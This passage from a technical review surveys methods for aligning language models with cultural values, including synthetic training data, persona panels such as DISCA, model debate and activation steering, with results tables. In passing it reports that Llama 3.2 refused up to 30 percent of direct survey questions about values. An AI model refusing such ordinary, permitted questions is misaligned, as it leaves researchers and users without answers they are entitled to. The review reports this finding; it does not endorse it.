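In one conversation, a 35-year-old security guard in a Chinese shopping mall gives a 45-year-old tourist directions to the restroom and then offers to walk there with him. According to the label, the guard offers because Chinese culture expects courtesy toward older people. The example shows how the method turns values into behavior and how easily a model can attribute ordinary politeness to a culture.

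Liu and colleagues tested the models on 44 World Values Survey questions, using descriptions of 1,000 real respondents per country. They measured how often the model gave the respondent's own answer, and how far its answers as a whole were from the country's. For the second measure they used Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) log(Pᵢ(k) / Qᵢ(k))

Here M is the number of questions, Pᵢ(k) is the share of the model's answers to question i that chose option k, and Qᵢ(k) is the share in the survey. A perfect match gives 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with CLCA and with several other kinds of training data.

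| Training data | Divergence (lower is closer) | Respondents' answers matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations and intents (CLCA) | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| CLCA without discarding bad conversations | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intents only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations about math problems | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia pages about the cultures | 0.601 | 32.4% |
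| Role-played conversations about local food, holidays and music | 0.613 | 31.5% |

Training on conversations about cultural facts did not help, which fits the earlier evidence that knowing facts about a country and expressing its values are different abilities. Training on math conversations produced about a fifth of CLCA's reduction in divergence, so some of the improvement comes from almost any further training. The table doesn't include a test with the wrong culture. If training on Mexican conversations improved the match with Japan as much as training on Japanese ones did, the gain would come from practice at playing characters.

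Llama 3.1 8B also improved the most. CLCA reduced the divergence for six of the seven models, though for Mistral 7B only from 0.608 to 0.603. For Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence rose from 0.482 to 0.488. But Qwen2.5 7B before training was closer to the survey than every other model after training, so the choice of model mattered more than CLCA.

CLCA isn't strictly self-training, because a much larger model writes the conversations. It also uses more outside information than CultureSPA. Its role-play prompts describe each country in phrases taken from Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as "highly hierarchical" for China. Through the map, the training data draws indirectly on the survey Liu and colleagues used for the test.

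Unlike Xu and colleagues, they asked people from each country to check some of the data. Reviewers accepted 79 percent of the sampled intent labels that mentioned cultural expectations, but only 61 percent of the German ones. The sample included five conversations per country, and reviewers sometimes disagreed completely, with one calling a conversation excellent and another calling it impossible for the culture.

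### Later methods and the data they need

Work from 2026 still uses models to write training data but often gives them more information. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* generates about 1,000 examples per culture for the task a model will perform. It keeps each culture's data separate to prevent interference between cultures, whereas Xu and colleagues got better results by combining data across cultures.

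*NORMCRAFT* (2026) trains one model to write the norms that apply to a situation, and a second model uses them to answer without any further training. On SafeWorld, a test of culturally appropriate answers, this approach covered 18.0 percentage points more of the relevant norms than fine-tuning the answering model did. On another dataset, training raised the share of norms covered by a very small norm-writing model from 28 to 77 percent.

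*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from real people's survey answers. A model receives a respondent's age, sex and other details, and their answers to a group of related questions. It then writes a realistic dilemma, a reply that fits those answers and a reply that conflicts with them. This produced about 500,000 comparisons from 2,000 respondents in 20 countries. Developers can use the comparisons for DPO as if people had compared the replies.

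| Method | Who writes the training data | Outside information about the culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CultureSPA, by Xu and colleagues | The model itself | The country's name; lists of similar and different countries in one version |
| CLCA, by Liu and colleagues | A larger model | Descriptions based on Hofstede's dimensions and the cultural map; published social norms |
| *NORMCRAFT* | A trained norm writer guides the answers | Examples of norms |
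| PLURAL, by Agarwal and colleagues | Three larger models | Individual respondents' survey answers |
| ACE-Align, by Luo and colleagues | No model; the data comes from the survey | Distributions of survey answers within groups |

Researchers can check what the models write against real answers. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 of the generated comparisons and judged 98 percent faithful to the respondent's answers, though they found errors such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Nobody can check CultureSPA's data this way, because no person answered its questions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that simulated data in general may repeat the stereotypes of the model that wrote it. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a review that covers both CultureSPA and CLCA, argues that cultural competence often requires native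 raters or carefully designed training data.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the survey answers add. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 comparisons that models wrote from invented Indian personas, and another on 5,000 that models wrote from Indian respondents' answers. They tested each copy on 900 everyday dilemmas covering nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance between those ratings and India's real scores.

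| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 comparisons from invented personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 comparisons from survey respondents | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All comparisons from survey respondents (about 18,000) | 0.943 | 27.7% |

Training on what the models already knew about India reduced the error, but training on the same amount of data based on real answers reduced it more than twice as much. Human evaluators in India, Japan and Brazil also compared replies without knowing which model had written them. About 66 percent of the time, they picked the replies from the model with the full survey-based training as more typical of their country, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

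The comparison with invented personas covers only India, which is a fairly easy case. Agarwal and colleagues note that India is closer to the world average than Brazil is, so a model can get better at matching India partly by becoming less distinctive. For this reason, they tested the survey-based data on Brazil, but they did not test the invented personas there.

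## Does a panel of simulated respondents do better than one?

A prompt that says "answer as a person from Brazil" uses one imaginary person to represent a whole country. Pollsters question many people, and a persona panel imitates this by having the model answer as several people or groups from the country and combining the answers. In several tests, panels matched people's answers better than a single description of the country did, but in some tests naming only the country worked better than a panel. Averaging the answers works about as well as more elaborate ways of combining them.

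### Why one persona can overshoot

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They assigned the models contrasting pairs of personas, such as a conservative and a progressive person. They scored each persona from −1 to 1 on nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old, and measured the straight-line distance between the two personas' scores in each pair.

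Overall, personas changed the models' choices more than the same characteristics changed people's choices. The difference was largest for politics. Conservatives and progressives in the original experiment made similar choices, but GPT-4o's two political personas were 0.48 apart. The progressive persona reversed GPT-4o's usual preference for saving people of high social status, while no group of real participants reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-4o's answers as a progressive were also farther from real progressives' answers (1.16) than its default answers were from those of participants in general (0.85).

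The evidence is weaker for nationality. GPT-4o's choices changed a lot only with political personas, but its Western and Eastern personas matched people from those regions somewhat better (0.84 and 0.72) than its default answers matched participants in general. Another weakness of a single national persona is that it reflects whichever person the prompt's writer had in mind, while values within a country vary with age and social position.

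### How DISCA builds and combines a panel

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, present a method called DISCA, short for Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. For a dilemma with two options, it takes these steps:

1. Write four personas for the country, using World Values Survey records.
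2. Give the model the dilemma once with each persona and once with none, and record how strongly it favors one option over the other.
3. Average the four personas' results to get a consensus, and mix this with the default result.
4. Search near the consensus for a small improvement that no persona strongly opposes.
5. Mix the outcome with a running average of earlier outcomes for the same country.

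Three of the personas represent young, middle-aged and older adults, and the fourth represents the whole population. A program calculates each group's average answers on ten topics, including religion, trust and national pride, and turns each average into one of four set phrases. The young American persona, for example, is moderately religious, guarded toward strangers and morally conservative on contested issues.

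The four American personas are very similar. Apart from age, they differ only in national pride and in how strictly they oppose the kinds of acts the survey asks people to justify. The middle-aged and whole-population personas have identical values. A panel like this leaves out most of the variety among Americans because it describes the average member of each age group.

In step 2, DISCA uses the scores a model gives to possible next words before it picks one. The gap is the score for answer B minus the score for answer A, after some rescaling. The larger a positive gap, the more strongly the model prefers B. DISCA also asks each question with the two options swapped, to cancel any bias toward one letter. Some commercial services don't reveal these scores, so developers could not use this form of DISCA with them.

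Suppose the default gap is 0.1 and the four personas' gaps are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The consensus is their average, 0.6, so the panel suggests a shift of 0.5.

### How much should disagreement matter?

Dao-Sy and colleagues argue that a developer should trust a panel less when its members disagree. To make this precise, they assume that each persona's gap equals the gap that would match the country's people, plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance t². The average gap across N personas then has an error e with variance t²/N.

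Let d be the true shift needed, from the default gap to the one that would match the country's people. The panel estimates this shift as d + e. If a program applies only a fraction g of the estimate, it misses the target by

g(d + e) − d = (g − 1)d + ge

Because e averages zero, the mean squared error is

(1 − g)²d² + g²t²/N

The first term is the cost of moving too little, and the second is the cost of following the panel's random errors. The best fraction is the one at which the derivative with respect to g is zero:

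−2(1 − g)d² + 2gt²/N = 0

Solving for g gives the shrinkage rule:

g = d² / (d² + t²/N)

In the example, the four gaps differ from their average by 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.26, and dividing by three gives an estimated variance of 0.087. If the true shift needed is 0.5, then g = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.087/4) = 0.92, so the program should apply 92 percent of the suggested shift. With ten times the variance, the best fraction falls to 0.54.

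DISCA can't calculate this fraction because it depends on d, the distance between a country's people and the model's default, which the panel is meant to estimate. Four gaps are also too few to estimate the variance reliably. Dao-Sy and colleagues therefore use the rule only to guide the general shape of their method, in which more disagreement should lead to a smaller correction.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. All four personas run on the same model, so they can share a mistaken idea about Ethiopia and agree closely on a wrong answer. Averaging does not remove the shared error, and the agreement makes that answer look more reliable.

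### The refinement and the running average

In step 4, DISCA tries 64 random shifts around the consensus. For each shift, it checks whether the new gap would be closer than the default gap to each persona's gap and to the consensus. It counts a move away from a persona's gap 2.25 times as heavily as an equal move toward it. The 2.25 comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh losses and gains. This weighting discourages shifts that move far away from one persona's gap, but does not rule them out. DISCA then averages the 64 shifts, giving more weight to those with better scores.

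It repeats the search with 64 new shifts and compares the two results, s₁ and s₂. A reliability gate decides what fraction r of their average to keep:

r = exp(−(s₁ − s₂)² / 0.04)

If the two results are 0.1 apart, DISCA keeps 78 percent of the refinement. If they are 0.3 apart, it keeps only 11 percent.

The gate affects only this refinement, while the shrinkage rule concerns the whole shift toward the consensus. How far DISCA moves toward the consensus depends on how evenly the search spreads its weight over the 64 shifts. In the two models with the most detailed records, DISCA typically gave the consensus about two thirds of the weight and the default about one third. In one of these models, the consensus tended to get more weight when the personas disagreed, whereas under the shrinkage rule it should get less. The other model showed no clear relationship between disagreement and the consensus's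 weight.

Step 5 relies on earlier dilemmas. After each dilemma, DISCA updates the country's running average by combining 90 percent of the old average with 10 percent of the new outcome. The average has no effect on the first 50 dilemmas, but its weight in the final score then rises to 93 percent by the last of the 310, leaving 7 percent for that dilemma's own content.

The running average also combines every kind of dilemma, so it makes a model's answers about, for example, age and species more alike. Each answer depends on which questions came before it, so a chatbot that answers single questions from users in many countries could not use this step in the same way.

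### Results on moral dilemmas

The main test used data from *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which extends the Moral Machine to more than 100 languages and includes 40 million human responses. That study found that most of the 19 models it tested matched human preferences poorly, although they did about as well in languages with little training text as in others.

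Dao-Sy and colleagues tested seven open models on 310 dilemmas for each of 20 countries, in the country's own language. The dilemmas covered six preferences:

- humans over animals
- women over men
- the young over the old
- the fit over the unfit
- people of high social status over people of low status
- more lives over fewer

The error is the straight-line distance between the model's six preference rates, each between 0 and 1, and those of the country's people. Because DISCA had stored its intermediate results, the researchers could also recalculate the error with some steps left out. The table shows average errors over the 20 countries.

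| Model | Default | Consensus only | Consensus and running average | Full DISCA | Reduction with full DISCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.794 | 0.643 | 0.668 | 21% |
| Magistral 24B | 0.403 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 13% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.344 | 0.346 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.564 | 0.465 | 0.466 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 20% |
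| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 0.638 | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.571 | 10% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 3% |

DISCA reduced the error by 10 to 24 percent on six models and by 3 percent on the smallest. It improved the match for 14 to 20 of the 20 countries, depending on the model. With Phi-4, the error for the United States fell from 0.50 to 0.24, but the error for Iran rose from 0.40 to 0.53.

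A model's error can shrink without the model learning which preferences are strong and which are weak. Llama 3.3's error fell by 21 percent, but its six preferences still didn't correlate with people's. In all 20 countries, it chose to save the larger group less often than people did.

The simpler version in the fourth column did at least as well as full DISCA on six of the seven models. Averaged over all seven, the error fell from 0.55 to 0.51 with the consensus alone, and to 0.45 with the running average added. So about 60 percent of the gain came from the running average, and some of that may have little to do with culture, since the error measure rewards less extreme answers. The running average made Magistral's results worse, however.

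Leaving out the refinement, the most original part of DISCA, slightly lowered the error on every model. The gate worked as intended, keeping less of the refinement when the personas disagreed more, but the refinement made almost no difference because it was typically at most about 1 percent of the size of the consensus gap.

A majority vote among the personas worked worse than averaging their probabilities. On Qwen2.5 7B, voting gave an error of 0.431 and averaging gave 0.387, both without a running average. A vote ignores how strongly each persona favors an option, which probably explains the difference.

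The choice of default answers also affects how large the improvement looks. For Qwen2.5 14B, which is not in the table, DISCA beat one set of default answers in 18 of 20 countries. When Dao-Sy and colleagues used default answers calculated together with the personas' answers, DISCA beat them in only 10, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

### Was it the panel that helped?

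Dao-Sy and colleagues directly compared a panel with a single description on Phi-4. For the single description, they added a paragraph to the prompt giving a country's average values on the same ten topics. This reduced the error only from 0.454 to 0.452, while the consensus of the four personas reduced it to 0.378.

The four personas can be similar, which makes it less likely that the panel does better because it combines different viewpoints. Another possible explanation is that the persona prompts, unlike the paragraph, tell the model that it is a particular kind of person and should weigh moral dilemmas through that person's values. Running one of the four personas alone would separate these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

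The survey data may not be essential either. In another comparison, Phi-4 answered as six personas that had social and demographic details but no survey statistics. Averaging their answers gave an error of 0.364, slightly lower than that of the survey-based consensus without the running average. This worked only with long descriptions; one-sentence versions of the personas gave an error of 0.460. The wording and detail of a persona may matter more than whether its values come from a survey. That would also fit the finding that giving DISCA another country's profile made its results only slightly worse.

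### Other tasks

Dao-Sy and colleagues also tested the panel on tasks other than crash dilemmas. NormAd is a set of short stories about etiquette in different countries, and the model judges whether the behavior in each story is acceptable there. In MAKIEval, the model writes short free-form passages. MENAValues covers opinions in the Middle East and North Africa, and CDEval has questions based on Hofstede's dimensions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. GlobalOpinionQA appears twice because the researchers used two versions of it.

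| Test | Measure | No country named | Country named | Average of personas | DISCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NormAd | Correct answers (higher is better) | – | 55.4% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| GlobalOpinionQA, two options | Distance from survey (lower is better) | 0.367 | – | 0.359 | 0.319 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, original options | Distance from survey (lower is better) | 0.613 | – | 0.569 | 0.584 |
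| MAKIEval | Local references in 288 passages (higher is better) | 8 | – | 49 | 47 |
| MENAValues | Distance from survey (lower is better) | 0.660 | 0.642 | 0.647 | 0.662 |
| CDEval | Correlation with Hofstede's scores (higher is better) | – | 0.268 | 0.137 | 0.127 |

DISCA clearly beat a plain average only in the first GlobalOpinionQA test, where it also had the advantage of the running average. The plain average did better in the second test, which left the running average out. The second test also excluded all questions from the World Values Survey, so the personas could not repeat the data the researchers had used to write them.

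Two of these tests also compared the panel with a single paragraph about the country's values. On NormAd, the paragraph did almost as well as the panel, with 57.4 percent of answers correct. On the second GlobalOpinionQA test, the average of the four personas was clearly closer to the survey than the paragraph, whose distance was 0.593. This is probably because averaging several personas spreads the probability over more options, which helps when a test scores the whole distribution of answers.

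For MAKIEval, the model wrote one passage without a persona and one as each of the four personas, and DISCA chose among the five. The panel helped when the writing task did not mention the country, because the personas were then the only source of information about it. When the task named the country, the passages DISCA chose contained fewer local references than those written without a persona (189 compared with 245). Similarly, on NormAd, DISCA lowered accuracy from 74.8 to 70.8 percent when the prompt stated the relevant rule of etiquette. Personas can evidently make a model rely less on more specific information in the prompt.

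Naming the country worked better than DISCA on MENAValues and CDEval. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that seven of the 14 countries in MENAValues had no World Values Survey records, so their personas came from the combined records of the other seven. But DISCA also did worse for the seven countries with their own records, with a distance of 0.671 compared with 0.648 for naming the country.

Their explanation for CDEval is more convincing. Hofstede's dimensions measure something different from the ten topics in the personas, while a country's name lets the model draw on anything it knows about the country. The panel made the 20 countries' answers differ more from one another than naming the country did, but it ranked the countries less accurately.

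### Personas based on individual respondents

A panel can represent more of a country's variety if each persona comes from a real person. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn individual respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short descriptions of each person's values. The model under test then answered 35 other World Values Survey questions as each of these people. To predict a country's answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option across the personas.

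The experiments covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden, lie at the outer edges of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the panel predicted average answers more accurately than a prompt that named the country. It also did better than a panel of personas with only demographic details. Predictions improved the most for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana. Much of the gain came from the first few personas, after which adding more made little difference.

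Some of the test questions, however, are close to the survey questions the descriptions are based on. A model told how important God is to a person can easily predict how important religion is to them. Adding the person's nationality to the description helped only modestly, which suggests that most of the information came from the survey and relatively little from the model's associations with the country's name.

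Seo and colleagues found that knowing some of a person's survey answers did little to improve predictions of their other answers. The two results are compatible, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a national average. The form of the information may also matter. Abels and colleagues got better results when they presented survey answers as written descriptions rather than as examples. Wang and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they turned survey answers into norms.

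Even this panel gave less varied answers than real people do. Raising the temperature spreads a model's probability over more options, but it also tends to pull the average answer toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, qₖ is the new probability, and rₖ is the option's number on the scale. A temperature T above 1 spreads out the probabilities, and β is set to keep the average answer the same. T for each question was chosen using all the other questions. The adjustment made the spread of answers much more like that of real respondents.

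### Debate between models

Personas played by a single model all share its gaps in knowledge. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, combined different models instead. They chose seven small ones whose developers had trained them on different mixes of languages, and tested all 21 possible pairs on about 2,600 NormAd stories from 75 countries. The models did not play people from those countries. Each debate went as follows:

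1. Both models read the country's name, a relevant rule of etiquette and the story. Each then decides whether the behavior fits the rule, breaks it or does neither.
2. Each model comments on the other's decision.
3. Each model reads both comments and makes a final decision.
4. If the two still disagree, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, reads the debate and decides.

The table shows average accuracy. The first three rows are averages over the seven small models.

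| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| One small model, without the rule | 48.6% |
| One small model, with the rule | 66.9% |
| One small model, after reviewing its own answer | 68.9% |
| Two small models debating, with the larger model as judge | 76.3% |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

Debate improved on a single small model by about 9 points, but asking the judge directly worked even better. Only two of the 21 pairs did better than the judge alone, and only by half a point. In another version, each model could choose to review its own answer or comment on the other model's. That version averaged 75.6 percent, and its best pair, Gemma 2 and the Korean-English model EXAONE 3, reached 80.4 percent.

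The judge accounts for only part of the improvement. Before its decision, the two models in a pair were right 69.1 and 74.2 percent of the time on average, up from 66.4 and 67.5 percent when they worked alone. Different models also made different mistakes. Choosing the correct answer whenever at least one of the two models gave it would result in 81.9 percent accuracy.

Ki and colleagues also checked whether debate made accuracy more even across cultures. They divided the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so that 1 means equal accuracy. The average ratio was 0.905 for single models without the rule, 0.960 for single models with the rule, 0.964 for the judge alone and 0.972 after debate. Most of this improvement, like most of the improvement in accuracy, came from telling the models the rule.

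The prompt stated the rule, so the models mainly had to decide whether a story fit it. The experiment suggests that debate can help models apply a norm, but it doesn't test whether debate helps them use what they know about a culture.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) gives each debater a persona with a culture, an occupation, an education and priorities such as family harmony or individual achievement. From the second round on, the debaters are prompted to look for common ground and to turn culture-specific details into general principles. This favors answers that several cultures could accept, which is a different goal from matching one target culture's values.

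## Can cultural values be shifted inside the model?

Steering changes a model's activations while it answers, without changing the prompt or the weights. On questions about names, cities and customs, steering improves answers less than naming the country in the prompt does, but it keeps the model's writing more varied. Steering can also shift a model's answers about values, but moving them along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map also moves them along the other.

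### How a steering vector works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called its activation. The activation passes through a series of layers, 42 in Gemma2-9b, and each layer adds something to it based on the token and those before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

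A steering vector for Turkey captures how the sentence "I live in Turkey" changes these activations. A researcher makes and uses one as follows:

1. Give the model a set of questions that each begin with "I live in Turkey", and record the last token's activation at a chosen layer.
2. Do the same for the same questions without that sentence.
3. Average the activations in each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.
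5. Add the result to the activations at that layer while the model answers other questions.

In symbols:

v = average of h(questions with the country) − average of h(questions without it)

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, h′ is the new activation and α sets the strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations for two questions are (3, 4) and (7, 1) with the sentence about Turkey, and (2, 5) and (4, 2) without it. The averages are (5, 2.5) and (3, 3.5), so the steering vector, their difference, is (2, −1). If a new question has the activation (1, 6), steering with a strength of 1 changes it to (3, 5), and a strength of 2 changes it to (5, 4). A strength of −1 moves it the opposite way, to (−1, 7).

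Both sets contain the same questions, so whatever is specific to a question largely cancels out. In the example, the sentence changed the two activations by (1, −1) and (3, −1), which are similar directions. If the changes had pointed in opposite directions, their average would have been close to zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences agree in direction. A stable vector then also takes fewer examples to compute.

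### Finding the right layers

To find out where Gemma2-9b adapts its answers to a country, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. One run used an English prompt such as "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", which the model would complete with George. The other used a Russian translation with the options labeled A and B. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the Russian run into the English one, one layer at a time.

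Copying at an early layer made little difference, because later layers drew on the English prompt again. Copying at a late layer made the model answer with a letter, which means that the activation already contained the finished answer to the Russian prompt. Copying between about layers 23 and 30 made the model more likely to answer "2", for Sergey. That answer still used the English prompt's numbering, so the copied activation had changed which culture the answer fit without transferring the Russian prompt's answer.

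The same layers mattered when the copied activation came from a prompt that named the country, and the effect was stronger. Language and an explicit country name therefore seem to work through the same part of the model, with language giving a weaker signal, which fits the explicit-implicit gap. In other models, the country starts to matter somewhat earlier. *The Culture Within* found that the country began to affect the model's reaction to a false norm at layers 10 to 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 and 18 to 22 of 48 in Gemma 3.

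### Steering toward a country's facts

Veselovsky and colleagues then steered Gemma2-9b on their questions about names, cities, food, customs and laws. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the country when each question offered two options. The "other countries' vector" is the average of the vectors for the other four countries.

| Country | Country not named | Other countries' vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
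| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

Steering with a country's own vector helped for every country, but it achieved only 25 to 63 percent of the improvement from naming the country. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because they use the best layer and strength for each country.

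The gains also varied by type of question. With vectors made from translated prompts, the score on city questions rose from 43 to 80 percent. On Veselovsky and colleagues' own questions about food, traditions and laws, it rose only from 56 to 61 percent, while naming the country in the prompt gave 79 percent. On CulturalBench it rose from 75 to 77 percent. So steering helped most on questions that mainly required inferring where the user lived, and much less on questions that required knowledge of local customs.

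The vectors seem to carry a fairly general signal about the country. A vector made only from questions about names also improved answers about cities and food, and vectors made from English prompts worked in other languages.

It is harder to explain why the other countries' vector helped. It may make the model favor whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. But because the model chose between one local and one American option, the vector might only steer it away from the American one. The result for the United States fits this second explanation, because the vector worked best there when the researchers subtracted it instead of adding it.

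The five-option version of the test helps to check this:

| Country | Country not named | Other countries' vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

This time the researchers also added the vector for the United States, and American answers rose from 22 to 37 percent. A vector that only meant "not American" would have made them rarer. Avoiding American answers could still explain part of the gain for the other countries, since a model that stops choosing one option must choose the others more often. France is the weakest case, since even its own vector raised the score only to 31 percent. Much of the French gain in the two-option test may therefore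 have come from avoiding the American answer.

### Is steered writing more varied?

Steering reduced the variety of Gemma2-9b's writing much less than naming the country did. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a dragon's diary entry, and had it complete each one 30 times. They then measured how similar the 30 texts were in meaning. Across the five languages, the average similarity was 0.33 with no country named, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with the country named.

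GPT-4o also compared pairs of texts and judged which relied more on stereotypes. In every language except French, it rated steered texts as less stereotyped than texts from prompts that named the country. It also rated them as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Most of these differences are uncertain, because the margins of error overlap in every language except English for stereotypes and Bengali for faithfulness. No one from these cultures judged the texts.

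Examples from Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that a vector can steer a model toward a region more than a country. When steered toward Turkey and asked to describe a traditional dance, the model chose the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. For a local dish, it chose a Syrian dip. Steered toward Bangladesh, it described a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and steered toward Russia, it gave a recipe for Ukrainian borscht. The answers for Turkey may be varied and free of clichés about the country partly because they describe other places. The July 2026 version of the study emphasizes a trade-off between fitting the country and producing varied text.

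Steering probably preserves variety because it is a small intervention. Veselovsky and colleagues added the vector at one fairly late layer and only to the tokens the model was generating. A sentence in the prompt, by contrast, can affect the computation at every layer.

### Features and neurons linked to cultures

A steering vector made by subtracting averages is hard to interpret because it combines all the changes that the country's name causes in the model's activations. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from parts that people can inspect. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, a feature for olives and olive oil was active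 for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

Khanuja and colleagues ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the model and kept the features that revealed most about which country a statement described. For each country, they took the average activity of these features, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the difference back into a vector to add to the model's activations. The statements came from an existing dataset and from GPT-4.1, so this method uses outside information beyond a country's name.

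They compared steering against a prompt that said "I am from" and the country's name, on the same kind of writing tasks that Veselovsky and colleagues used. Two language models judged each pair of texts, and a disagreement counted as a tie. On faithfulness to the culture, steering won 48 percent of comparisons and lost 24 percent. On including less common cultural details, it won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. Combining steering with the prompt did better still, beating the prompt alone on faithfulness in 55 percent of comparisons.

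Steering's advantage may come partly from how Khanuja and colleagues chose its strength. For each country, they picked the lowest strength at which the steered texts scored higher than the prompted ones and were still fluent. They did not tune the prompt's wording in a comparable way.

Results also differed by country. For Thailand, steering beat the prompt on faithfulness in 19 of 25 comparisons and lost 3, but it won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, and won 5 and lost 10 for Israel. Adding the country's name to the prompt reversed both losing results, to 13 wins and 5 losses for Egypt and 9 wins and 6 losses for Israel. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the vectors for Egypt and Israel contain relevant knowledge but don't identify the country clearly enough on their own.

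The steering vector can also be trained. *YaPO* (2026) learns one from preferences between answers, using the features of a sparse autoencoder. In tests covering five languages and 15 cultural contexts, it did better than the unsteered model and an earlier method that learned its vectors without such features. The gains were largest when the prompt did not name the culture.

Other researchers have looked for neurons, the individual units that make up a layer. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off neurons linked to culture in general clearly lowered six models' scores on a cultural test but had little effect on tests of general language understanding. The researchers had identified these neurons with a limited set of questions about cultural knowledge, yet switching them off also affected the models' understanding of cultural values.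 This suggests that models use some of the same neurons for cultural facts and cultural values. But adjusting those neurons to produce a particular country's values is much harder than switching them off.

Researchers don't agree on where such neurons are. *Neuron-Level Analysis* found them mostly in the early and middle layers, while *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found them mostly in the upper layers. The second study also found that 57 percent of the neurons tied to a specific culture were not tied to its language, so models partly separate culture from language.

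The language of a question still strongly influences how a model processes it. *Language over Content* (2025) found that a model's internal paths overlapped more for questions about different cultures in the same language than for questions about the same culture in different languages. This is compatible with Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that English vectors work in other languages, because a vector only needs to have a similar effect at one layer, even if the rest of the computation differs between languages.

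### From facts to values

A model that suggests Turkish names and dishes doesn't necessarily express Turkish values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered values directly. They first turned the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into dilemmas at work, in the family and in legal settings. For example, the question about how important religion is became a dilemma about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

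Direct questions had worked badly on their three small models. Llama 3.2 refused up to 30 percent of them, and 40 percent of Qwen3's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. With the dilemmas, Dang and colleagues could read the scores the model gave to the two options before it wrote anything:

P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

Here z₊ is the score for the option at the secular or self-expression end of an axis, and z₋ is the score for the opposite option. If z₊ is 2 and z₋ is 1, P is 0.73. Averaging P over many dilemmas and converting the results to the survey's scales gives the model a position on the map.

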